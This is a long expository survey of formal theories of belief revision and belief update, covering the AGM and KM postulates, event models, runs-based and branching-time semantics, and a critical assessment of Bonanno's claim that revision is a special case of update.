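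Suppose the agent believes only that the lights match, so s2 and s3 are tied as the most plausible states, with s1 and s4 tied below them. The photograph of room B is modelled as an upgrade by b, which makes s2 the single most plausible state, so the agent concludes that both lights are on. The robot's visit is modelled as the assignment b := true, which makes b true at every state and doesn't change the ranking. Both lights are still on in s2, and only B's is now on in s3. Since these two states are still the most plausible, the agent believes b and has no opinion about a, as it should.

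The assignment also has a reduction axiom. The agent will believe a factual sentence after the robot's visit exactly when it already believes the sentence with b replaced by the tautology ⊤. "The lights match" becomes a ↔ ⊤, which is equivalent to a. The agent does not believe a, so it will lose its belief that the lights match.

Winslett's operator gives the same result here, but the assignment needs no measure of closeness between worlds because the event specifies what changes. This helps with disjunctive inputs, where Winslett's operator cannot distinguish a robot that turns on a light only if it finds none on from one that resets both switches.

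The first robot needs an event model with three events. One changes nothing and has the precondition that at least one light is on. The other two have the precondition that both lights are off, and one turns on A's light while the other turns on B's. If both lights are off at the start, exactly one is on afterwards. The second robot also needs three events, but they have no preconditions. One leaves only A's light on, one leaves only B's on, and one leaves both on. All three outcomes are possible from any starting state. The sentence a ∨ b is true after either robot finishes, but the event models differ.

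Preconditions also handle the case where the cup may be broken. If filling the cup has the precondition that the cup is intact, states with a broken cup have no successor, so the agent drops them, as in credibility-limited update.

The drawback of event models is that someone has to specify the events. Katsuno and Mendelzon's operators need only the input sentence and a ranking around each world, so we can use them when we know what has become true but not how. If we do know how, an event model can represent that knowledge directly.

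The same language can combine both kinds of change. Suppose that after the robot's visit the agent sees a photograph showing that A's light is off. An upgrade by ¬a makes s3 the most plausible, so the agent concludes that only B's light is on. It could also infer that both lights were off before the robot arrived, but expressing this requires a language that can refer to the past.

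## Models that represent time and events

The AGM and KM postulates cannot express what an agent infers about the past, such as that both lights were off before the robot came. They relate old beliefs and an input to new beliefs, but do not specify which moment the input describes, how the agent learned it, or whether anything happened in the meantime. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern criticize the literature for so rarely describing the scenario behind a change of belief.

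They also find the usual contrast between static and changing worlds somewhat misleading, because revision requires only that the sentences keep their truth values. "The block is on the table" can be true now and false later, but the truth value of "the block is on the table at time 0" doesn't change when somebody moves the block.

### Runs, observations and conditioning

Friedman and Halpern describe a system by its runs. A run is one complete course of events, which gives the states of the environment and the agent at each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point is a run together with a moment. The agent's state at a point is the list of sentences it has observed so far. The agent knows whatever is true at every point where it has the same list.

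Before observing anything, the agent has a plausibility ordering over sets of runs, in which some sets may be incomparable. It believes φ if the set of runs where φ is true is more plausible than the set where φ is false. Each observation eliminates the runs in which the agent would not have made it and leaves the ordering over sets of the remaining runs unchanged. This is conditioning, as in probability theory, but with an ordering in place of numbers. Friedman and Halpern assume that observations are always true and that the agent never forgets them.

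The agent always changes its beliefs by conditioning, but what it concludes about the two lights depends on its initial ordering. Suppose it observes that the lights match, and at the next moment that B's is on. If the lights cannot change, the first observation leaves one run that stays in w2 (both on) and one that stays in w3 (both off). The second eliminates the run in w3, so the agent concludes that both lights are on, as it did after seeing the photograph. If the lights can change, there is also a run that goes from w3 to w4 (only B's on). An agent that cannot compare this run with the one that stays in w2 keeps both, as it should after the robot's visit.

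### The assumptions behind revision

Friedman and Halpern obtain AGM revision from four conditions:

- Atomic sentences keep the same truth value throughout a run.
- The ordering of runs is total.
- The agent does not rule out any consistent sentence in advance.
- Observing φ gives the agent no information beyond φ itself.

For every AGM revision operator ∗ and every consistent belief set K, some system that meets these conditions has an agent who starts with K and believes K ∗ φ after observing φ. Conversely, in every such system, the agent responds to its first observation as some AGM operator would.

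The same holds for later observations if they are consistent with all the earlier ones. Otherwise, no run is left and the agent's beliefs are inconsistent from then on. In this respect, conditioning resembles a public announcement in dynamic epistemic logic. Unlike conservative upgrade, conditioning guarantees that observing φ and then a compatible ψ has the same effect as observing φ ∧ ψ.

The condition that an observation gives no extra information is stronger than it looks. In one of Friedman and Halpern's examples, an agent is often outdoors and hardly ever in the basement, but her children often leave the basement light on. If the light is on, she is still more likely to be outdoors. But if she *observes* that it is on, she must be in the basement, because she can only see it from there. The AGM postulates cannot represent this difference because their only input is the sentence "the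 basement light is on".

In its full form, the condition also requires that the agent could observe any consistent sentence. Someone testing a circuit cannot meet this requirement, because they see the values on the output lines but never directly observe that a component is faulty. Friedman and Halpern offer a weaker condition for such cases, which gives AGM revision only for sentences the agent can observe.

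### The assumptions behind update

For KM update, the language has finitely many atoms and each state of the environment corresponds to one possible world. Observations again give no extra information, but now each describes only the moment when the agent makes it. The other two conditions are:

- Any sequence of worlds is possible.
- To compare two runs that start in the same world, the agent finds the first moment at which they differ and prefers the run with the smaller change there, whatever happens later.

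"Smaller" refers to a distance between worlds, which may leave some changes incomparable. An operator satisfies (U1) to (U8) if and only if some system of this kind produces it. This theorem also covers repeated updates, because the system must match the operator after every series of observations.

These conditions lead to update. Suppose that the agent considers w possible and then observes φ. Among the runs that have reached w, it prefers those that go next to a φ-world closest to w. No later observation can make it reconsider this step. Any world can follow any other, so a run can always continue, and the agent prefers even a drastic change later to a larger change now. Runs that start in different worlds are incomparable, so the agent cannot rule out one in favor of another. It therefore separately updates each world it considers possible, as Katsuno and Mendelzon require.

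### The borrowed car

Friedman and Halpern use a story about a car to show what is wrong with this preference for late changes. A woman parks outside her house with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but she then notices that the tank is no longer full. The table gives three runs that could explain this.

| Run | Parks | Is indoors | Comes out | Checks the tank |
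|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never full | parked, not full | parked, not full | parked, not full | parked, not full |
| Borrowed | parked, full | away, full | parked, not full | parked, not full |
| Sudden loss | parked, full | parked, full | parked, full | parked, not full |

A revision agent infers that the tank was never full, because the run in which the tank was never full is the only one where nothing changes. The agent must have only assumed that the tank was full, since a true observation would have ruled out that run.

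An update agent infers the sudden loss. The last two runs first differ while the driver is indoors, when the car leaves in one run and nothing changes in the other. The agent prefers the run in which nothing changes at that moment, even if her husband has a key and often takes the car.

We expect the driver to consider that someone borrowed the car. She can do so by conditioning if she ranks the run where nothing happens first, the run where the car is borrowed second and the run with the sudden loss third. She believes that the car has not moved when she comes out, but gives up that belief about the past when she checks the tank. This ordering meets neither the conditions for revision nor those for update.

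Friedman and Halpern concede that the fault lies partly in how they represent the KM postulates, which do not mention the past, and that other orderings might satisfy the postulates and explain the missing fuel differently. But the postulates themselves also cause a problem, because they make the result of an update depend only on the current beliefs and the input. The driver has the same beliefs about the car when she comes out as when she parked, so she must respond to the missing fuel exactly as if she had noticed it immediately after parking, when nobody could have used the car.

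Update guarantees that if the agent's beliefs are true and it receives sufficient information about a change, its new beliefs are also true. An observation φ is sufficient if no φ-world is closer to the old world than the actual new world is. Seeing the car outside the house is not sufficient if someone has used it, because a world where nothing has changed also fits the observation and is closer. The agent then wrongly concludes that nothing has changed, and it may never correct this mistake because it does not reconsider the past. Friedman and Halpern conclude that update is safe only if there is always enough information to identify what has changed. They think this condition is plausible for databases but less so for agents that reason about actions.

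The assumption that any world can follow any other is also too strong, as the broken cup example shows. For example, if someone is unsure whether Mr Bond is dead and then sees him alive, they should discard the worlds where he had died.

### Explaining an observation by events

Update requires, for each world, a ranking of the worlds it might change into, but Katsuno and Mendelzon do not explain where this ranking comes from. In *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, Boutilier derives it from a ranking of events. Boutilier thinks people can specify a ranking of events more easily, because they often know what kinds of events occur and what effects those events have.

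An event e assigns to each world w a set e(w) of possible outcomes, and each world has its own plausibility ranking of events. To update w by φ, the agent first explains φ by finding the most plausible events that could make it true at w. It then predicts what else those events would have changed by keeping all their outcomes where φ is true. As in KM update, the agent does this for every world it considers possible and combines the results.

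For example, a database records that Fred earns $40,000 and has job level N, but not whether he works in Purchasing or Finance. It then receives the information that he earns $50,000. In Purchasing, the most plausible explanation is a raise of $10,000 without a promotion. In Finance, the most plausible event is a raise of $5,000, which would not explain the new salary, but the next most plausible event, a promotion, would. The updated database therefore implies that Fred is still at level N if he works in Purchasing, and at level N + 1 if he works in Finance. Winslett's operator would leave his level unchanged in both cases, because a promotion changes more atoms than a raise alone.

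Several KM postulates can fail in this model. (U2) fails if the most plausible event changes the world but leaves the input true. Suppose an agent believes that A's and B's lights are both on, and that somebody usually turns off B's at ten o'clock. If it observes after ten that A's light is on, which it already believed, it may reasonably conclude that B's is now off. Boutilier restores (U2) by adding a "null event" that changes nothing and is the most plausible event in every world.

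(U3), (U5) and (U8) can fail if no event explains the input from some open world. Boutilier then treats the input as unexplainable for the whole belief set and makes the result inconsistent, which violates (U3) if the input is consistent. The inconsistent result can also violate (U8), because updating only the worlds from which some event explains the input would give a consistent result. (U5) can fail because φ may have an explanation from every open world while φ ∧ ψ lacks one from some of them. All three postulates hold if every consistent input has an explanation from every world. Adding a "miracle", an event less plausible than all others that could lead to any world, ensures this.

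Boutilier states that the remaining postulates, (U1), (U4), (U6) and (U7), hold in every event model, but (U7) can fail if the agent cannot compare some events. For example, suppose both lights are off. Ann is more likely to turn on just A's light than both, and Ben is more likely to turn on just B's than both, but the agent cannot compare Ann's actions with Ben's.

- If the agent observes a, the best explanations are that Ann turned on A's light or that Ben turned on both.
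- If it observes b, the best explanations are that Ben turned on B's light or that Ann turned on both.
- If it observes a ∨ b, the best explanations are that Ann turned on just A's light or that Ben turned on just B's.

World w2, where both lights are on, is a possible outcome of the first two inputs but not of their disjunction, so (U7) fails. It still fails if a null event and a miracle are added. If the rankings of events are also total, however, all the postulates hold, including (U9).

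Boutilier doubts that we should always add miracles. Suppose nobody in Finance can earn more than $80,000, and the database receives a report that Fred now earns $90,000. The sensible conclusion is that he works in Purchasing. In another example, an agent believes that a solution is an acid, but a litmus strip dipped in it turns blue. No event could cause this if the solution is an acid, so the agent should first revise its belief about the solution and then update. An inconsistent result is useful here because the agent then has to reconsider its earlier beliefs, whereas (U3) would hide the problem.

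### Update as the effect of an action

Boutilier's agent observes something and looks for its cause. Lang, in *Belief Update Revisited*, argues that KM update is unsuitable for observations and that its input should be the effect of an action. In one example, an agent believes that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, then sees Bob leave. It should conclude that Alice was not in the office and that nobody is there now. But if it updates by "Bob is out", it reaches no conclusion about Alice, because update never eliminates a world the agent initially considered possible, so it keeps the one where Alice is in and Bob is out.

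Revision can deal with such cases if its sentences include times, for example "Bob is in the office at time 1". Friedman and Halpern show that adding times to the atoms of an update system brings it close to meeting their conditions for revision. The ordering of runs may still be partial, and an agent still cannot observe today what will be true tomorrow, but they consider neither difference serious. They conclude that much of the difference between revision and update lies in the language we use to describe a process. *AGM Revision of Beliefs about Action and Time*, by Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, develops a revision theory for a language with sentences about both actions and times.

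Lang illustrates the method with two university laboratories. On Monday, Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob heads the mathematics lab. On Tuesday, the agent hears that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads the mathematics lab. If the agent assumes that people usually keep such jobs, it concludes through revision with times that Bob resigned on Tuesday and that Alice is still in her post. With most update operators, it would learn that Charles heads the mathematics lab but reach no conclusion about whether Alice is still in her post.

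Times matter even more in the office example than Lang acknowledges. Lang says that if people tend to stay where they are, the agent should reach the same conclusion whether it sees Bob leave or only sees later that he is out. But if it only sees that he is out, the simplest explanation is that nobody has moved and Alice has been in the office all along. The two observations therefore support opposite conclusions about Alice, and "Bob is out" could describe either one.

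In Lang's view, updating by φ is like sending out a robot with the instruction "make φ true" and getting no report. The arrows between worlds that connected update with conditionals now represent what the robot might do in each world. Without a report, the agent must keep every outcome from every world it considers possible, as (U8) requires. Together, (U1) to (U3) mean that the robot can carry out any consistent instruction from any world, and that it changes nothing if φ is already true.

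Lang proves that an action corresponds to some KM operator and input exactly when it is possible in every world and repeating it changes nothing further. "Make sure that B's light is on" qualifies, but "press the switch" does not, because a second press undoes the first. Tossing a coin also fails to qualify, which explains why it was a difficult case for (U2).

Lang also follows the arrows backwards, defining the weak reverse update of ψ as the set of worlds from which the action could have led to a world where ψ is true. Suppose the robot makes sure that B's light is on, and the agent then sees that A's is off. Under Winslett's operator, the robot could have started only from w3 or w4. Since the agent knows that the lights matched before, it can infer that both were off. The strong reverse update of ψ is the set of worlds from which the action is certain to make ψ true, which is useful for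 planning.

Del Val and Shoham (1993), in *Deriving Properties of Belief Update from Theories of Action (II)*, had already derived update from theories of action and found reasonable operators that violate the KM postulates. Boutilier objects that their approach invents an action for each input instead of explaining the input by known actions. This objection matters if the input is an observation with an unknown cause, but it matters less on Lang's reading, where the agent knows which instruction the robot received.

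### Preferred histories

Berger, Lehmann and Schlechta (1999), in *Preferred History Semantics for Iterated Updates*, model beliefs about a changing world by ranking histories, which are finite sequences of worlds. A history explains a series of observations if its worlds make them true in the right order, and a single world can account for several observations in a row. The ranking is total, and removing worlds from a history always gives a better one, because Berger and colleagues assume that things tend to stay as they are. The agent believes whatever is true in the last world of all the best histories among those that explain its observations.

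Suppose the agent observes that A's light is on, then that B's is on, and then that they are not both on. If it initially ranks all one-world histories equally, it believes after two observations that both lights are on, because w2 alone explains them. No single world explains all three observations. If the agent thinks the most likely change is for one light to go off as the other comes on, the best history is w1 followed by w4. It now believes that only B's light is on, and that the two were never on together.

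If it makes the first two observations in reverse order, it ends up believing that only A's light is on. But its beliefs before the last observation were the same in both cases, so this method, like the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, requires more than a belief set. Berger and colleagues think update should depend on order in this way because we usually trust the most recent information about a changing situation.

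Although these histories describe a changing world, each step satisfies all the AGM postulates and can violate some KM postulates, because the agent assumes a change only when it has to. If a new observation is compatible with its beliefs, the agent adds the observation to them, as (K∗3) and (K∗4) require. This gives the right result for the photograph but not for the robot's visit, which supports Lang's view that we should treat observations and actions differently.

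Berger and colleagues also prove a representation theorem for operators that come from rankings of histories. Its main condition rules out circular preferences. An earlier theorem covered histories of length two, but they show that a straightforward extension of it to length three fails, even with only two possible worlds.

### Branching time

A history includes only what the agent actually observes, but the AGM postulates also compare the agent's responses to different possible inputs. *Belief revision in a temporal framework* (Bonanno 2006) represents these alternatives as branches in time. Each instant has at most one immediate predecessor but can have several immediate successors, at which the agent receives different information. *Semantic structures for one-stage and iterated belief revision* (Bonanno 2007) starts with structures for a single revision, which generalize the choice functions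 of rational choice theory, and extends them to branching time.

A frame assigns two sets to each state s and instant t. ℬ(s, t) contains the states that the agent considers possible, and ℐ(s, t) contains those compatible with the information it receives at t. The agent is informed that φ only if ℐ(s, t) is exactly [φ], so φ must be all the information it receives. An atom's truth value depends on the state, not the instant, so only beliefs and information change with time.

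The table lists the properties that correspond to the AGM postulates. Each property must hold for every state s, every instant t and any immediate successors t′ and t″ of t. For (K∗7) and (K∗8), the 2006 paper gives only modal axioms, but the two axioms together are valid on exactly the frames with the property in the last row.

| Postulates | Property of frames |
|---|---|
| (K∗1), (K∗6) | none needed |
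| (K∗2) | ℬ(s, t′) ⊆ ℐ(s, t′) |
| (K∗3), (K∗4) | if ℬ(s, t) and ℐ(s, t′) overlap, then ℬ(s, t′) = ℬ(s, t) ∩ ℐ(s, t′) |
| (K∗5) | if ℐ(s, t′) is not empty, then ℬ(s, t′) is not empty |
| (K∗7), (K∗8) | if ℐ(s, t″) ⊆ ℐ(s, t′), and ℬ(s, t′) and ℐ(s, t″) overlap, then ℬ(s, t″) = ℬ(s, t′) ∩ ℐ(s, t″) |

Bonanno calls the property for (K∗3) and (K∗4) the Qualitative Bayes Rule because it corresponds to conditioning a probability on evidence the agent had not ruled out.

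The last property compares two alternative branches. Suppose an agent believes at t that both lights are on. At t′ it hears that they are not both on, and concludes that only A's is. At t″ it instead hears that B's light is off. This is more specific than the information at t′ and compatible with what the agent believes there, so the agent must also believe at t″ that only A's light is on. Bonanno's Kripke-Lewis frames represent such alternatives with a selection function, which is unnecessary here because the branches represent them.

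In any model on a frame with these properties, the agent's responses satisfy the AGM postulates if the information is true in at least one state. Conversely, for any AGM response to φ and to φ ∧ ψ from a consistent belief set, there is a model that reproduces it. Bonanno's *Axiomatic characterization of the AGM theory of belief revision* gives one logic for the first six postulates and a stronger one for all eight.

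Information in these frames can be false, unlike Friedman and Halpern's observations, so an agent can receive two contradictory reports in succession and still have consistent beliefs. The same properties apply at every instant, so the frames can represent repeated revision, but they hardly restrict how one revision affects the next. *How to keep on changing your mind, dynamically* (2007) gives a complete axiomatization of Bonanno's logic and adds axioms for iterated revision.

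Bonanno notes that to represent update, truth values would have to depend on the instant as well as the state. The robot's visit then fits the Qualitative Bayes Rule too. The agent initially considers two states possible. In s2, both lights are on before and after the visit. In s3, both are off before it and only B's is on afterwards. After the visit, b is true in both states, so the information that B's light is on eliminates neither. But the agent no longer believes that the lights match, because they have stopped matching in s3.

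## Whether revision is a special case of update

If sentences specify times, update resembles revision of beliefs about a whole course of events. Logicians have also tried to treat revision as a kind of update. This works for any single belief set but not for all belief sets at once, and they disagree about what to conclude from that.

### One belief set at a time

Peppas, Nayak and colleagues (1996) concluded in *Revision vs. Update* that, for a fixed belief set K, "revising K is much the same as updating K". More precisely, if K is consistent and ∗ is any AGM revision function for K, there is an update operator ⋄ such that K ⋄ φ = K ∗ φ for every input φ.

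To construct such an operator, start with the ranking of worlds that produces ∗, which exists by Grove's theorem and puts the worlds in [K] first. Then give each believed world w a ranking of its own:

1. w comes first, alone.
2. The other believed worlds come next, all tied.
3. The remaining worlds follow in their original order.

Worlds outside [K] can have any faithful rankings, because an update of K never uses them.

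If φ is true in some believed worlds, each of those worlds is its own nearest φ-world. For a believed world where φ is false, the nearest φ-worlds are all the believed φ-worlds, since they rank before everything outside [K]. The union of these sets of nearest worlds is [K] ∩ [φ], as (K∗3) and (K∗4) require. If φ is false in every believed world, all believed worlds have the same nearest φ-worlds, because the rankings agree about the worlds outside [K]. These are the φ-worlds that ∗ selects.

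For example, an agent believes that the two lights match, and would conclude that only A's is on if it learned that they differ. The construction produces these rankings for the two believed worlds:

| Starting world | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2 (both on) | w2 | w3 | w1 | w4 |
| w3 (both off) | w3 | w2 | w1 | w4 |

When the agent sees the photograph of room B, the input is b. World w2 leads to itself, and w3 also leads to w2 because w2 comes before w4 in w3's ranking, so the agent concludes that both lights are on. This explains why the b-state closest to s3 in Bonanno's photograph model is s2, even though s4 differs from s3 in only one light.

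The operator satisfies (U1) to (U9), so we can apply it to other belief sets, but the results may be strange. If an agent is certain that both lights are off and learns that B's is on, then under this operator the agent concludes that A's is on as well. The ranking around w3 suits an agent who also considers w2 possible, and we can infer little from it about how a room with its light off would change.

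Not every update of K is a revision of K, since the robot's visit violates (K∗4). But if K is complete and the update satisfies (U9), the two operations coincide, because the ranking around the only believed world is also a system of spheres around K. The dispute therefore concerns agents who consider more than one world possible. Nayak, who wrote the 1996 paper with five others, later returned to the question in *Is Revision a Special Kind of Update?* (Nayak 2011).

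### Keeping only the nearest outcomes

The construction above starts with a ranking around K and derives rankings around individual worlds. A year earlier, Becher had gone in the other direction with an operation called lazy update. It starts with a positive numerical distance from each world to every other, and a world's distance to itself is zero. The distance from K to a world v is the smallest distance from any believed world to v.

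Ordinary update finds the nearest φ-worlds for each believed world and keeps them all. Lazy update keeps only the φ-worlds nearest to K as a whole, so it discards an outcome if a smaller change would turn another believed world into a φ-world.

In Becher's example, someone moves into a new office after hearing that there are ants in it if and only if there have been ants before. They then see an ant. Ordinary update allows that there were no ants until this one came in, perhaps drawn by leftovers from yesterday's party. Lazy update excludes this, because no change is needed if there were ants from the start. The person therefore concludes that there have been ants before.

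Becher proves four main results about the two operations:

- If K is complete, they give the same result.
- If K is consistent, every world that lazy update leaves open is also open after ordinary update.
- If φ is compatible with K, lazy update is the same as expansion.
- Lazy update satisfies (K∗1) to (K∗8).

The last result follows because distance from K ranks all worlds, with the believed worlds first, and so gives a system of spheres. Becher treats an inconsistent K separately, setting every world's distance from it to zero. Lazy update by a consistent φ then selects all the φ-worlds and so restores consistency, which ordinary update cannot do.

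If distance is the number of atoms that differ, ordinary update is Forbus's operator and lazy update is Dalal's. This is why, in the example with three lights, Forbus's operator kept both candidates for a ∧ ¬c, but Dalal's dropped the one that required two changes.

Lazy update needs more information than ordinary update, however, because it compares changes that start in different worlds. Suppose the agent believes that the lights match and then learns that they differ. The smallest change from w2 is B's light going off, which gives w1. The smallest change from w3 is B's light coming on, which gives w4. Ordinary update keeps both outcomes, whatever the sizes of these two changes. Lazy update keeps both if the changes are equally large. If going off has size one, coming on has size two, and all the other changes involved have size three, lazy update keeps only w1.

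An update operator therefore does not determine a revision operator, even though both can use the same distances. A ranking around each world identifies the smallest changes to that world but does not compare them with changes to another world. Friedman and Halpern's systems for update omit this comparison by treating runs that start in different worlds as incomparable. With the comparison, an agent can learn about the past, as in the last example, where it infers that both lights were on before B's went off.

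Areces and Becher developed lazy update into what they call analytic revision, which also covers infinite languages. They prove that, for a fixed K, analytic revision and AGM revision correspond exactly. By Becher's theorem, distances between worlds always produce an AGM revision. Conversely, suitable distances exist for every AGM revision of K, and they can be chosen using the rankings described above.

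The correspondence is no longer exact for several belief sets at once. The AGM postulates allow an agent to revise each belief set using an unrelated ranking, but analytic revision uses the same distances between worlds for all of them. Areces and Becher therefore add two postulates relating the revisions of different belief sets, and show that these, together with (K∗1) to (K∗8), characterize analytic revision.

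The distances connect the revisions of different belief sets. In a finite language, suppose that [K] is the union of [H] and [H′], so that an agent with beliefs K is unsure which of two descriptions is correct. If [H] is closer to its nearest φ-worlds than [H′] is to its own, revising K by φ gives the same result as revising H. If [H′] is closer, it gives the same result as revising H′. If the distances are equal, the agent keeps the worlds from both revisions. (U8) would require the agent to keep both sets of worlds in all three cases.

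Areces and Becher mention that the AGM postulates already imply a similar rule for inputs, called Ventilation. Revising K by "φ or ψ" must give K ∗ φ, K ∗ ψ, or the beliefs common to both. Analytic revision extends this pattern from uncertain inputs to uncertain starting points.

Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta independently proposed much the same operation in *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* (2001). According to Areces and Becher, the two definitions are equivalent apart from some differences in the underlying structures. Lehmann and colleagues worked with finite languages and left open how to characterize revision when distances are not symmetric. Areces and Becher's theorem covers that case. Asymmetric distances are natural if distance measures how hard it is to get from one world to another. For example, walking into room B is enough to turn its light on but not off.

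The same distances give a ranking for every belief set, so an agent can revise repeatedly without a separate rule for changing its ranking. Becher doubts that this account of repeated revision is intuitive. The account also cannot satisfy all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, because they require how an agent revises to depend on more than its current belief set.

### Deriving the update postulates from the revision postulates

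Bonanno's 2026 paper proves the fixed-K conclusion formally, without comparing rankings. Its main theorem is that every axiom of the modal logic of update is a theorem of the modal logic of revision. Every operation that satisfies the axioms for revision therefore also satisfies those for update, so revision is a special case of update.

Most of the work is already done, because (U1), (U3), (U4) and (U5) are the same as (K∗2), (K∗5), (K∗6) and (K∗7) if K is consistent. Closure is also common to both. Bonanno derives the other three postulates as follows, stated here in terms of belief sets:

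- (U2): If a consistent agent believes φ, it does not disbelieve φ. By (K∗3) and (K∗4), revising by φ is then the same as expanding by φ, which adds nothing new.
- (U6): If K ∗ φ contains ψ, then (K∗7) and (K∗8) make it equal to K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ). If K ∗ ψ contains φ, it is equal to K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) too, so K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ.
- (U7), in Bonanno's version: Suppose that K ∗ φ and K ∗ ψ both contain χ. By (K∗7), revising by φ ∨ ψ makes the agent believe φ → χ and ψ → χ. By (K∗2), it also believes φ ∨ ψ, so it believes χ.

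Katsuno and Mendelzon's own (U7) differs from Bonanno's, but revision satisfies it too. If a world is nearest to K among the φ-worlds and also among the ψ-worlds, no world that satisfies either input is nearer. The containment therefore does not depend on Bonanno's reading of (U7).

The revision postulate (K∗3) also follows from the update postulates. Updating by φ is the same as updating by the conjunction of φ with a tautology. By (U5), any belief this produces would also result from updating by the tautology and then adding φ. By (U2), updating by the tautology leaves K unchanged. So K ⋄ φ is contained in K + φ, as (K∗3) requires. In the example of the robot's visit, expansion leaves only w2 open, while update leaves both w2 and w4.

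This leaves (K∗4) and (K∗8) as the postulates that revision has and update lacks. Bonanno concludes that there is "no conceptual difference between the two notions" because revision is a special case of update. But the theorem leaves out (U8), which relates the update of K to the updates of individual worlds. Bonanno considers (U8) more a condition on the semantics than a real axiom, and the conclusion depends largely on that judgement.

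### Surprising inputs

Bonanno makes a stronger claim about strong update, the version that satisfies (U9). According to the 2026 paper, strong update differs from revision only on unsurprising inputs, which are those the agent does not initially believe to be false. The report that B's light is on is one such input.

Bonanno's 2024 draft listed two differences between revision and update. First, (K∗4) is stronger than (U2). Second, (K∗8) applies to any K, while (U9) covers only complete belief sets. The 2026 paper tries to eliminate the second difference with the lemma that removes the restriction from (U9). If the lemma were true, the only remaining difference would be the one between (U2) and (K∗4), which concerns unsurprising inputs.

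The robot example showed that the lemma is false, but it does not refute the claim about surprising inputs, because the agent had not disbelieved b. The example with three lights does refute that claim. Its agent considers 000 and 011 possible, so it believes that A's light is off, and it uses Forbus's operator, which satisfies (U9).

| Starting world | After updating by a | Compatible with ¬c? | After updating by a ∧ ¬c |
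|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100 | yes | 100 |
| 011 | 111 | no | 110 |

If the agent updates by a and then simply adds ¬c, only world 100 is left, and it believes that B's light is off. If it updates by a ∧ ¬c, worlds 100 and 110 are left, and it has no view about B's light. But (K∗8) requires it to believe that B's light is off in the second case too. Both a and a ∧ ¬c are surprising inputs, so no AGM revision of K matches this update on both.

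World 011 shows the same gap in the proof as w3 in the robot example. It contributes nothing once the agent adds ¬c to the result of updating by a, but its nearest (a ∧ ¬c)-world, 110, still affects the result of updating by a ∧ ¬c. Bonanno's revised version of March 2026 and the copy on his university website both retain the lemma and its proof.

No counterexample of this kind exists with two lights. An agent with incomplete beliefs considers at least two of the four worlds possible, so a surprising input can be true in at most two worlds. If a further condition rules out one of them, only one is left to choose. If it rules out neither, the input is unchanged. With three lights, there are enough worlds for the two operations to give different results.

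The lemma would also prove more than Bonanno wants. Suppose that the unrestricted version of (U9) holds, and let its first input be a tautology. By (U2), updating by a tautology leaves K unchanged, so the postulate becomes:

if ¬ψ ∉ K, then K + ψ ⊆ K ⋄ ψ.

This is (K∗4) in its expansion form. Since (K∗3) already holds, every strong update of K would satisfy all the AGM postulates. That would include the update that gives the right result for the robot's visit, which we know violates at least one of them. The 2026 paper's definition of strong update includes the unrestricted postulate, so for a fixed consistent K it defines AGM revision.

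Bonanno is therefore right that a single postulate can account for the difference between strong update and revision, but that postulate is (K∗8) for incomplete belief sets. Adding it to (U1)–(U5) yields (K∗4). The difference affects both surprising and unsurprising inputs.

A weaker version of the claim is true. For any update of K by a single surprising input φ, some AGM revision gives the same result, because the AGM postulates allow the agent to settle on any non-empty set of φ-worlds that some sentence describes. We therefore cannot tell the two operations apart from one response to a surprising input, though two related responses may be enough. One response to an unsurprising input can be enough, as it is after the robot's visit.

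### Letting the belief set vary

So far, we have held one belief set K fixed and compared how an agent would respond to different inputs. The result changes if we also compare different belief sets. (U8) implies monotony, and the example of the three agents who learned that the lights are not both on showed that AGM revision cannot be monotonic. Therefore, no single operator can satisfy both the AGM postulates and (U8) for every belief set in a language with two independent sentences.

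This does not contradict Peppas and colleagues' theorem, because the update operator in their theorem may be different for each K. We can freely combine AGM revision functions for different belief sets, but not update operators, because (U8) relates an operator's results on different belief sets.

Suppose an agent is certain that both lights are off, and then sees in the photograph that B's is on. It would probably conclude that only B's light is on (w4), since it has no reason to change its mind about A's. Now suppose it initially believed only that the lights match, so that w2 and w3 were both possible. If the agent is updating, (U8) requires that w4 still be a possible outcome. But revision excludes w4, because w2 was already possible and fits the photograph. Each response is reasonable and matches some update operator, but no update operator gives both.

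Someone who thinks that revision is a special case of update can reply that an agent has only one belief set at a time. If we know only how the agent would respond to various inputs from that belief set, we can always explain its revisions as updates, so we cannot tell from its responses alone that it takes the world to be static. But some updates cannot be explained as revisions, because an agent that gives up a belief on receiving an input consistent with its beliefs violates the AGM postulates.

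The other side can reply that (U8) is what distinguishes update. Aravanis and Koutras say that their version of the postulate captures the "distinctive pointwise nature" of update, meaning that the updates of individual worlds determine the update of the whole belief set. This fits the intended interpretation, since whether the robot turns on a light depends on whether the light was off, not on what else an observer thought possible. In the construction for a fixed K, by contrast, w3 leads to w2 only because the agent also considers w2 possible. If the agent's beliefs were different, we would have to change the ranking around w3, even though the rooms were the same.

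The second reply seems to be the stronger objection to Bonanno's claim that there is no conceptual difference between revision and update. The containment theorem shows that revision meets every condition on update that concerns K alone, but the theorem does not constrain how the agent would update a different belief set.

Revision and update can both start from Becher's distances between worlds, without either being a special case of the other. They differ in whether the agent compares outcomes across starting points. An agent looking at the photograph should compare them, because a world that already fits the evidence is a better explanation than one that would have had to change. An agent watching the robot should not, because the robot enters room B whether the room's light is on or off, and turning on the light is no less likely than finding it already on.

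## Learning a fact and supposing it

The agent who sees the photograph and the agent who watches the robot both learn something, and most authors describe revision and update as responses to information. Bonanno argues that we can instead read both theories as accounts of supposition. The Kripke-Lewis frames suit this reading because their central rule depends only on conditionals the agent already believes, so the agent never has to come to believe φ.

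Bonanno (2026), in *Supposing and learning*, goes further and holds that AGM is best read as a theory of supposition and that several of its postulates are wrong for learning. If so, databases and robots might need a different theory, since they have to respond to information.

### Louis and Private Jones

In Bonanno's main example, you believe that your colleague Louis is sociophobic, because he never comes to the department's many social gatherings. You missed yesterday's party and believe that Louis did too. If you suppose that he went, you think he would have been anxious and left early, because you still believe he is sociophobic.

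But if someone reliable tells you that Louis was at the party, you need an explanation. Perhaps he is taking medication for his anxiety, or perhaps you were wrong about him. Either way, you may not believe that he left early.

In the frames, Louis is sociophobic and absent at every state you consider possible. The closest states where he attended are naturally ones where he is still sociophobic. Learning that he attended takes you to a new state, where you consider different states possible and may no longer believe that he is sociophobic.

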